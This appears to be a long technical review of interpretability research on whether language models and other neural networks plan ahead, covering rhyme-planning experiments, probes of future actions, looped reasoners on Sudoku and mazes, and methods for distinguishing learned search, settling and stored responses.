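In an example with invented numbers, a model has written "His hunger was" and must end the line with "rabbit". Without that goal, it gives "a" a probability of 0.3 and "like" a probability of 0.1. Suppose the line would reach "rabbit" 2 percent of the time after "a" and 20 percent of the time after "like". Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.006 for "a" and 0.02 for "like", so "like" becomes more than three times as probable as "a". The formula doesn't specify how the model gets the second factor. The model might simulate ways of finishing the line, or it might have learned that animals often appear in comparisons.

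### A couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are convenient for studying whether a model chooses a later word in advance, because the first line determines where that word will come and roughly how it will sound. A model could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute for parts of the model. The substitute has 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They traced how these features influenced one another, then tested their findings by changing activity in the real model.

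The model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". By the line break, the sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead, without the comparison. The goal word therefore affected both the ending and the words before it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

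The researchers could also give the model a different last word to write toward. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the line break token. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in the inserted word 70 percent of the time. With "green" inserted, a poem about moonlight whose first line ended in "light" continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads sensibly to a word the model would probably not have chosen otherwise.

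Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the original model had not planned a word or their substitute model had failed to capture the plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe another model's activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots"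 to "cheese", reconstructed the activity from both versions of the description, and shifted the model's activity in the direction from the original reconstruction to the edited one.

With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activity instead of steering it had no effect on Opus 4.6. The experiment supports the idea that the model has a plan at the line break, but it covers only one poem, and the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer.

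### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues wanted a simpler test that other researchers could run on public models. They applied it to 23 of these, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used ten families of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had a language model write 105 opening lines for each. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they added this to its activity at one token near the end of the first line:

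1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines)

In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended with the natural one, except in the models that rhymed worst.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the final word from the second line of each couplet and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. The model then has no rhyme to match, so if it still completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", the earlier words in the line must favour that ending. In all 23 models, the word supplied came from the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme family favoured that family about as strongly.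 Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is a universal mechanism that appears in models with as few as a billion weights.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion with five Qwen-3 models. The largest, with 14 billion weights, produced a perfect rhyme for about 60 percent of 985 opening lines. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

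They then kept steering the model toward the new rhyme and gave it one of two second lines to finish, either the original or the one it had written under steering. If the model had written the steered line to prepare for the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to reach, but it made almost no difference. They traced the features and found that the model writes most of the line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

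The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues' test deletes only the final word and keeps the words just before it, so a model that chose its rhyme two or three words from the end could pass. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that carry most of the steering's effect, and these heads mainly influence word choice toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features in their larger models that prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", before the rhyme appears. Both sets of results therefore fit a plan for the last few words better than a plan for the whole line.

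Hanna and Ameisen's test could also have missed some planning. Their rule for finding rhyme features catches only some of them, and a strong push toward a rhyme may produce it regardless of the earlier words.

### Where the information is and where it matters

Changing a model's rhyme by intervening on the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than changing it by intervening at the line break. Making the activity at "wing" resemble "light" is much like changing the word itself, so a model that selected its rhyme only at the end of the second line, based on the last word of the first, would also switch rhymes. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

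Ma and Rui swapped activity between poems, which separates the effects of the two positions. The table shows their results from replacing the activity in every layer at once, with 100 lines for each model and position.

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the last word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
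| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect the rhyme at the line break even in the Qwen and Llama models, where swaps at that position had almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply copy information from the word before it, whether or not anything later uses it.

In Gemma-3-27B, the copy does matter. At around layer 30 of 62, swaps at the last word stop working and swaps at the line break start to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui transplanted only what those heads carried, 57 percent of lines took the new rhyme, nearly as many as when they replaced all the activity at the best single layer. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, and the success rate at that layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs.

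The result for Gemma-3-27B also shows less than the work on Claude did. The model stores something at the line break that determines the rhyme, but this could be a required ending sound rather than a chosen word. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so they could not tell whether the stored information shaped the words leading to it.

The two positions are easy to confuse, as one attempt to replicate the Claude result shows. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported a planning site in two small open models. According to a July correction, the effective position was the last token before the rhyme, where an inserted word can affect the output directly, and the line-break position had no effect on the rhyme.

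Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, followed this up in September with tests on four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Inserting a word at the line break strongly affected how the line began. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word came first in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the inserted word and keeps the original rhyme. Across 36 runs and 8,640 lines, including the controls, Jacopin found no sign that the insertion redirected the rhyme.

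These features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin selected them for the words they make a model output. A second test avoided this problem by replacing all the activity at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with activity from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect as small as 1.4 percent, far below the 70 percent that Lindsey and colleagues reported.

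Size probably explains part of the disagreement between these studies, because the models that fail at the line break include all the smallest ones. But Llama-3.1-70B also fails and the smaller Gemma2 9B succeeds, so design or training must matter too. Nobody knows which difference between the Gemma and Llama models is responsible. The methods also differed, as the Claude experiments inserted specific words, while most of the work on open models changed a sound.

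### Beyond poetry

The clearest evidence of planning outside poetry covers very short distances. In the task with "a" and "an", Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", while the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time. Strengthening features for the planned word had a much weaker effect when Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features. The feature for "accountant" must therefore raise the probability of "an" partly through other features that select the article.

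They found a similar mechanism for choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so a model that can work out a later word does not necessarily use it to choose an earlier one.

Maar and colleagues also tested answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark toward a different noun changed both the noun and the article before it. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to this task. Hanna and Ameisen likewise expect models to learn separate planning mechanisms for common tasks rather than a single planner for all of them.

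Most of the evidence over longer distances comes from decoding alone. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies at eight tokens ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found a similarly steep decline when models generated random sequences. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) reported that models arranging blocks represent a few of their upcoming moves, with accuracy falling as the number of steps grows.

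Stories might need longer plans. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories. Another model marked 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes at the end of one event predicted the types of later events, for at least four events ahead, better than guessing from how often each type occurred overall.

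But a reader can also guess what kind of event is coming. Jung and colleagues compared the probes with predictors that saw only the text so far, and the probes did significantly better only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes' ability to predict later events may therefore reflect what the story already makes likely rather than a plan the model has made.

The researchers also steered one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, toward or away from events that change relationships. Strong steering changed the share of such events as intended. The same procedure did not control Gemma-4-31B, although its next event was at least as easy to decode as OLMo's. The researchers steered OLMo at every token, which could have kept biasing the story, so the result does not show that the model had stored an event in advance and then wrote toward it.

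### Candidate words without a known comparison

The model seems to choose between two plans, since "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and suppressing one leads the model to use the other. Search would also require the model to score each word by the line it would lead to, which Lindsey and colleagues did not show. They traced the support for both words to the sound of "grab it", and a rabbit also suits a line about a carrot. A model could choose on those grounds before working out anything about the second line, much as the tic-tac-toe network chose moves from the look of the board.

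In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for alternatives in a model's activity. They trained small transformers to find a path through a network of numbered points, in problems with two correct paths and one decoy. They compressed the model's activity before its answer into a short code and measured how much the code revealed about each path. When the model answered correctly, its activity held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it had not taken as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45.

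So the models keep information about answers they don't give. But path merging, which doesn't compare paths, could produce the same result. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the information about the unused path would change the model's choice.

Pattern completion under a constraint explains the couplets at least as well as search does. The sound and subject of the first line suggest a last word, and that word and the text so far suggest the words between them. The link from "rabbit" to comparisons looks like the second factor in the earlier formula, supplied by a learned association rather than by trying out several lines. A stored response would not explain why the same mechanism also worked with a new goal when researchers inserted "green" into poems about other things.

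The process also differs from the settling in the spacetime attractor. A language model can't change a word once it has written it, and none of these experiments shows the goal word and the words before it adjusting to each other over repeated updates. One could test for search with a couplet that has two equally good rhymes, only one of which allows a sensible second line. A model that compared the possible second lines should favour that rhyme at the line break, and changing its estimate of either line should change which rhyme it chooses.

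## Reasoning written out or run in a loop

A reasoning model completes a text, reads its own completion as part of the next input, and continues. It can't erase a word it has written, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and try another. Of current AI systems, this comes closest to the repeated pattern completion that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed, with inner speech as one of their examples. However, each completion is a single pass through fixed layers, so the network doesn't have to settle into a stable state before the next one begins.

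The loop removes the fixed limit on serial steps, because each new token brings another forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) shows how much written intermediate results can help. It tested 11 language models on adding five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B was right 5 percent of the time when it had to answer at once, and 96 percent of the time when the prompt also contained the running totals. Because the researchers supplied those totals, the model had only one addition left to do, and the test doesn't show that it would have found the totals itself.

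Text also preserves the options a model has rejected, whereas the settling network in the maze kept almost no trace of the losing route. If a model writes that the left-hand path is a dead end, that statement is available as input to every later pass.

### Learning to turn back

Ma and Sojoudi proved that a small transformer can learn depth-first search from suitable examples. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that it can also learn this from reward alone. Their agent walks through a hidden tree in which every node either has *k* branches or is a leaf, and one leaf is the goal. It sees only the current node's name and whether that node is a branching point, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. An illegal move, such as going down the same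 branch twice, ends the attempt.

The agent is a simplified transformer with two attention heads. One looks up the moves the agent has already made from the current node and lowers their scores. The other uses the node's label to raise the score for moving up to the parent node at a wrong leaf and lower it at a branching point. Once the agent has tried every branch from a node, those branches all score even lower than moving up, so the agent moves up.

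Training begins on trees with one level. The agent learns to leave a wrong leaf and not to repeat itself, but in a deeper tree it doesn't reliably leave a node after trying all its branches. It then succeeds mainly when it happens to go straight to the right group of leaves. With *k* branches per node and *l* levels, the chance of that is 1/*k*<sup>*l*−1</sup>, or 1 in 27 for three branches and four levels. After further training on two-level trees, the agent finds the goal in any tree up to a chosen depth *L*, with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired. The training time used in the proof grows in proportion to *k*<sup>*L*</sup>. Simulations with three branches and up to four levels agreed with the theory.

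Yang and colleagues also studied trees in which the goal is more likely to be on some branches than others. If later rewards count for less, the best policy is to try the more likely branches first, and the agent learned to do this in simulations. It then searches in an order that training has stored in its weights.

The rules of the task strongly favour this result. Because repeating a move ends the attempt, an agent that leaves a branch half explored can never return to it, so depth-first search is the only strategy that always succeeds. The environment also signals when the agent has reached a wrong leaf. A model that searches in its own written reasoning usually has to recognise its failures itself, and the theorem doesn't cover how it would learn to do that.

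Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, treat planning as a depth-first search within the written reasoning. They trained language models from scratch to make a target item from a stock of materials. The prompt never contained the recipes, so the models had to learn them. One model gave each action directly, while another first wrote out how the recipes fitted together, covering ingredients before the items made from them. On tasks of up to five steps, the written reasoning raised the average success rate from 89.5 to 98.9 percent. It added 39 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps and 46 on longer ones. The direct model learned faster at first but levelled off lower, as one would expect if it relied more on stored responses.

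The model learned this procedure by imitating reasoning that Men and colleagues composed for its training text. It could also work through a recipe in this order without ever rejecting a candidate, so the gains are better evidence that writing out intermediate states helps than that the model searches.

The crafting models also generalized to longer problems much less well than the tree agent. After full training on tasks of up to eight steps, a model solved fewer than 3 percent of longer tasks in eight tries. Adding long tasks at 5 percent of their full proportion raised this to 11 percent, and adding them at 50 percent raised it to 79 percent. The tree agent's task may have been easier because the same simple rule works at every node.

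### When reward is enough to produce thinking

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, without telling them how to think. Hanna and Corrado asked when such training should produce thinking. They define a thought as an action that changes the agent's internal state but earns no reward and has no effect on the world. A thought also delays later rewards, and each step of delay multiplies them by a factor *γ* slightly below 1.

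An agent with the best possible policy never thinks under these rules. Whatever it would do after thinking, it could do now and collect the reward sooner. Thinking pays only while the policy is still imperfect. Let *v*(*s*, *τ*) be the reward the agent can expect in situation *s* with internal state *τ*. An improvement to the policy selects a thought that leads to state *τ′* only if

*γ* *v*(*s*, *τ′*) > the value of every action available now.

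Suppose the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, the best immediate action is worth 0.5, and the agent's behaviour after the thought is worth 0.8. The thought is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5, so training will favour it. This requires the agent to already contain better behaviour that the thought can call up.

Hanna and Corrado tested this on a five-by-five grid. They trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that output "A" before walking to the lower right corner and "B" before walking to the upper left. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in that order. It learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. When they blocked the letters, it learned much more slowly, and without the imitation stage it didn't learn the task.

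In this kind of thinking, the letter "A" activates a stored skill, and the agent doesn't look ahead or compare routes. A model that starts to reason at length after reinforcement learning may therefore be getting better at calling up what it already knows, so the longer reasoning is weak evidence that it has learned to search.

In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) dispute the importance of earlier training. They prove that on some tasks, even without pre-training, a policy with more computing time can do arbitrarily better than any policy with less. They also trained networks from scratch on 31 tasks and found that running the same weights more times usually improved performance. The two positions are compatible, because Hanna and Corrado's proof that the best policy never thinks assumes that the agent could, in principle, choose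 the best action immediately. A transformer of limited depth may be unable to do that, and thinking would then remain useful however long the transformer trained.

### Looping on a hidden state

A network can also feed its internal activity back into itself without turning it into words. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, trace recent interest in this to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025. That model has only 27 million weights and learned to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles from about 1,000 examples. It updates two internal states, one more often than the other. But a network without this hierarchy does about as well on Sudoku if it also runs the same layers repeatedly.

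Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, measured how much the repetition matters by replacing a network of 42 different blocks of layers with one that reuses two blocks.

| Network | Training puzzles solved | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 42 different blocks, each used once | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| Two blocks, used 21 times | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| Two blocks, with longer runs and improved training | 82.2% | 84.8% |

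The network of 42 blocks had 21 times as many weights and learned its training puzzles well, but almost nothing it learned carried over to new ones, as we would expect if it had stored responses. The smaller network had to learn a step it could apply many times, because it reused the same blocks.

Huang and colleagues trained their final model to start from random states and to tolerate noise. It solved 86.4 percent of new Sudoku puzzles after 16 rounds and 93.0 percent after 64. They then ran it from 128 random starts and kept the answer from the run whose state was changing least at the end, which raised the score to 99.8 percent. The same procedure solved 93.0 percent of a set of 30-by-30 mazes, on which ordinary networks scored zero.

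### What the loop computes

Huang and colleagues think that these networks learn attractors that correspond to correct solutions. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. They ran a similar network, normally limited to 16 rounds, for 512 rounds on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. The share it solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent. Its internal state kept changing until it found the solution and then became much steadier. It kept the solution to 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved, and on the other 16 it left the solution but later returned to it. On the puzzles it never solved, its state never settled.

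However, solved states are attractors only in a loose sense. Small disturbances in the most sensitive direction grew at first. In this network they died away within 16 rounds, but in a second network of a different design they lasted longer. Some designers now build settling into the stopping rule. The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) stops when its state stops changing.

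In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied how the Hierarchical Reasoning Model reaches its answers. On a single hard puzzle, its error often drops quickly, stays level for many rounds and then suddenly falls to zero. Sometimes the model settles on a wrong grid instead. Ren and Liu interpret these wrong grids as local minima in the number of broken rules, like the impossible cube in which the Necker network could get stuck. The model even failed on some puzzles with one empty cell because its training had included only very hard puzzles, and adding easier versions to the training data fixed this.

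Ren and Liu conclude that the model guesses instead of reasoning. "Guessing" describes the sudden solutions well, but the rounds are not independent guesses, because each starts from the state the previous one produced. It seems more accurate to say that the model settles into one of several attractors.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the same model as gradually refining a solution. Much of the disagreement with Ren and Liu comes from averaging, since they also found smooth improvement when they averaged over many puzzles, even though the model solves individual puzzles suddenly. Rodrigues and Kang showed that the model's state carries its developing solution by transplanting the state from another puzzle, which shifted the answer toward that puzzle's clues. Their probes also identified, with about 90 percent accuracy, which Sudoku rules the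 current answer broke. But removing the directions the probes relied on did no more damage than removing random ones, so it is still unclear how the model uses the rules.

The algorithm is clearer in one maze-solving network. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compared its answers with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes. Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks off any square with only one way out. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 percent of the time, including cases where dead-end filling gives a wrong answer. *NeuralSolver* (2024) reports another network that seems to work inward from the dead ends.

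Dead-end filling repeats a local rule and never proposes a route, so a network that uses it does not search, though it could easily appear to. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) shows a recurrent network whose output contained two routes on the fourth round and only the correct one on the seventh. The network may have compared the two routes, or it may have needed three more rounds to fill in a long dead end.

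### A plan before and after reasoning

Written reasoning can be checked against activity inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a walled grid and had it walk to a goal one move at a time. The model chose a best move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids, which were 7 squares wide, and 79 percent of the time on the largest, which were 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

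The researchers used a small nonlinear probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. Before the model reasoned, the probe identified about 75 percent of the squares correctly. A linear probe did much worse. More than half of the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the reconstructed grid, so many of them may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But an inaccurate reconstruction will sometimes make a bad move look good by chance, so that figure is hard to interpret.

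The plan decoder predicts the model's next ten moves all at once, so it can't base later moves on its predictions of earlier ones. It could still work out a route from the positions of the agent and the goal, so the researchers tested decoders of different sizes. A four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one, which suggests that the decoder wasn't working out most of the route itself.

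The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time from the model's activity before reasoning and 66.5 percent of the time from its activity afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For longer plans, the activity before reasoning was more informative. From that activity, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, which is low but far above the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode and later moves harder, possibly because the model doesn't need to keep later moves in its activity if it has written them down.

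The study doesn't show that the decoded plan guides the model. The researchers transplanted activity from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the kind of tokens the decoder had read didn't change the moves.

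### Whether this search is explicit

Search that happens in the text is not an explicit search procedure, because the loop that programmers wrote adds each token to the text but doesn't propose, score or choose routes. In the tree experiment, the model learned to try branches and turn back through reward training. The crafting model is a less clear case, because its designers wrote the procedure into its training text and the model learned to carry it out. Huang and colleagues' 128 restarts are an explicit procedure, since a program generates the candidates and selects one, even though each run settles on its own answer.

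Written search is easier to inspect than the computation inside the Sokoban or chess networks, because candidates and rejections can appear in plain words. Networks that loop on a hidden state produce no such record. Written search can also meet the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues use, if the model compares the routes it writes down and acts on the result.

But written reasoning may not describe the computation that determines the answer. In the grid task, the decoder predicted the next move better than chance before the model had written any reasoning. One route could be the most likely answer from the start, and the model could still write about two others before giving that answer. A rejected route in the text is evidence of search only if rejecting it affected the answer.

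## How to test a network for goal-directed search

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that researchers have no established method for determining an AI agent's goals. An agent that fails a task may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with a different goal may do well on a test because doing well serves that goal. Behaviour is also a poor guide to whether a network searches, since a network with a good store of responses can make the same moves without searching. Tests therefore have to examine how a network arrives at its choice.

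### What each account predicts

| | Decodable future steps | Several candidates at once | Separable score | Gain from extra computation | Effect of moving the goal representation | Larger or altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned search | Yes, including steps of rejected plans | Yes, stored separately, or examined in turn | Yes, one for each candidate | Yes, until it has examined the useful options | New plans lead to the new goal, unless shortcuts suit only the old one | Copes until it runs out of time or memory |
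| Settling | Yes, mainly for the plan it settles on | Yes, but overlapping, and only until one wins | No, the scoring is spread over the connections | Yes, until it settles | The whole plan shifts, if the goal is an input | Copes while its connections fit the problem, but may fade or get stuck |
| Stored responses | Sometimes, because the future follows from the present | Several actions, but not several plans | Only preferences among present actions | Little or none | Works only for goals that training covered | Fails when the problem looks unfamiliar |

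These predictions assume that each network uses only one mechanism, but a real network may combine several. The row for learned search also assumes that the network compares plans, not constraints or subproblems.

### Probing for future actions

Suppose an agent always acts the same way in the same situation, and its world has no randomness. Let *π*(*s*) be its action in situation *s*, and let *T*(*s*) be the situation that follows. Its action *k* steps from now is

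*a*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> = *π*(*T*<sup>*k*</sup>(*s<sub>t</sub>*)),

where *T*<sup>*k*</sup> means applying *T* *k* times. The agent's whole future therefore follows from its present situation, whatever happens inside it. Even for the agent with a table of best moves, a powerful enough decoder could work out the route from activity that records only where the agent is. A probe's accuracy shows how easy the future is to extract, and a stored plan is only one possible reason for that.

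In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared several kinds of Sokoban agent. They trained a predictor to predict each agent's next five actions, with and without access to the agent's internal computation, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. One agent was MuZero, a DeepMind program that runs a tree search on a learned model of the game. The predictor's accuracy on MuZero rose from 40 to 87 percent when it was given the sequence of moves that the search had visited most.

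If a network's activity improves prediction, that doesn't show that the network plans. The recurrent Sokoban network's activity improved prediction only moderately, and so did the activity of a plain network that Chung and colleagues classed as non-planning. They could not tell whether these gains came from stored plans or from activity that describes the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The plain network may also have planned a little, since they classed it by its training method and behaviour.

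Probes are even less able to separate search from settling. In the ring maze, a breadth-first search ends with the route through A and B to G in its memory, and the settling network ends with its activity concentrated on the same places, so a probe for the next three places would give the same result for both. Probing earlier doesn't solve the problem, because gradual refinement, revision of routes that don't work, growth from both ends and several partial plans at once can occur in either kind of network. All four are on the checklist that Du and Chung used to grade their AI agents' findings.

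### Changing the plan, the score or the goal

Experimenters can distinguish a plan from stored responses by patching, which copies activity from one run into another, or by ablation, which removes activity. If disrupting a later step changes the first move, the network is using more than a separate stored response for each situation.

Distinguishing search from settling requires a more specific edit. If a network searches, raising the score of a rejected route should make it select that route, without any change to the route itself. A settling network has no such score, so the experimenter would have to strengthen part of the route. The rest should then follow, as it did when Jensen and colleagues stimulated a single place.

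Patching components one at a time can also miss a mechanism that has several parts. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect on the rhyme. Replacing the three most likely heads together did almost nothing, but replacing five produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of lines.

Moving the goal can expose a network that has learned responses for only one goal, but reaching the new goal doesn't show that the network searches. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, a network that learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

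Eleven of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from mazes where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's preferred move at an important junction in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often redirect the network by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value.

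The network is therefore partly retargetable, but it may have learned only a general tendency to move toward cheese. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner that chose routes only by their length would ignore straight-line distance.

### Extra time and altered problems

Giving a network more time to compute can distinguish stored responses from settling and search, provided the network can use the extra time. The time a network needs could also distinguish settling from a search that tries one route at a time. If two mazes have equally long solutions, such a search should take longer in the one with more dead ends, whereas a settling network can eliminate many dead ends at once. A search that explores all routes in parallel would still be hard to distinguish from settling.

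Another test is to change the state from which the network starts. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path independent if it ends in the same state, or the same repeating cycle of states, wherever it starts. The rule

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (*x<sub>t</sub>* + 1) / 2

has this property, because it approaches 1 from any starting number. The rule *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *x<sub>t</sub>* + 1 does not, because its result always depends on where it began.

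To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues let a network finish two problems, then ran it again on each problem, starting from the other's final state. They compared each new final state with the original one for the same problem. Networks that returned to their original states did better on harder problems and made better use of extra time. Training changes that encouraged this property improved performance on harder problems, and penalizing it made performance worse.

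This test alone can't show whether a network is settling. A search that clears its memory before each problem would also give the same answer from any starting state, and so would a lookup table. A settling network with two equally good routes might fail the test, because its starting state can determine which route it produces. The test is more useful when researchers also observe the network's activity between the start and the finish.

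The results also depend on how the test problems are changed. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* varies maze size and the presence of loops separately. The network that had learned something close to dead-end filling failed on mazes with loops, where that method doesn't work. Larger mazes without loops would not have revealed this failure. A network can therefore fail on altered problems either because it stored responses or because it learned a general procedure that works only on certain kinds of problem.

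### Reading the weights

Reading a network's weights could distinguish all three accounts, because the weights determine what the network does with every input. Researchers could look for a routine that scores separate plans, connections that make neighbouring steps consistent with each other, or detectors that lead straight to actions. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast reading weights with tracing activity in a language model, which explains only what happens on a particular prompt.

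The method is hard to apply. The Sokoban network is unusually easy to interpret because its channels are laid out like the board, yet some of them remain unexplained. In Jensen and colleagues' trained networks, the functions of individual units were unknown, which made the connections harder to interpret.

### How a test can mislead

A probe may detect something that only correlates with the feature a researcher is looking for. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for king safety in chess, which might instead be counting the pieces on the board because the two are closely related. The earlier Sokoban probes had a similar fault, since they gave weight to spurious channels as well as to those that hold the plan. Training rewards a probe for using any channel that helps it predict, whether or not the network uses that channel to act.

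Causal edits avoid part of this problem but raise another. NicholasKees and janus ask what it would mean to make a network treat a king as safe without changing everything else that depends on the king's position. An edit might also change behaviour simply by damaging the network, so researchers need to compare it with equally large random edits.

A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on random labels that only the probe could learn. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the random one. For a maze network, one could assign a random "route" to every pair of start and goal. If the probe learned these as easily as the real routes, its success on the real routes would be weak evidence that the network encodes them.

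Testing whether interventions have the expected effects doesn't remove this problem. Researchers commonly say that a network carries out an algorithm if they can map its activity to the algorithm's variables so that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network meets this standard for any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. A researcher could then match a store of responses to a tree search. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, but these can miss information that a network stores in another form.

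Researchers may also look for candidate plans in the wrong format. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) expected a network to contain candidate plans with evaluations attached, which probes could detect. He, Taufeeque and colleagues later found competing routes in the Sokoban network, but no separate estimate of how well each would turn out. NicholasKees and janus warn that such experiments often test a narrower idea than the one researchers care about. A network may search over threats or groups of pieces instead of moves. The more it compresses these candidates, the more they will look like noise to someone who doesn't know the format.

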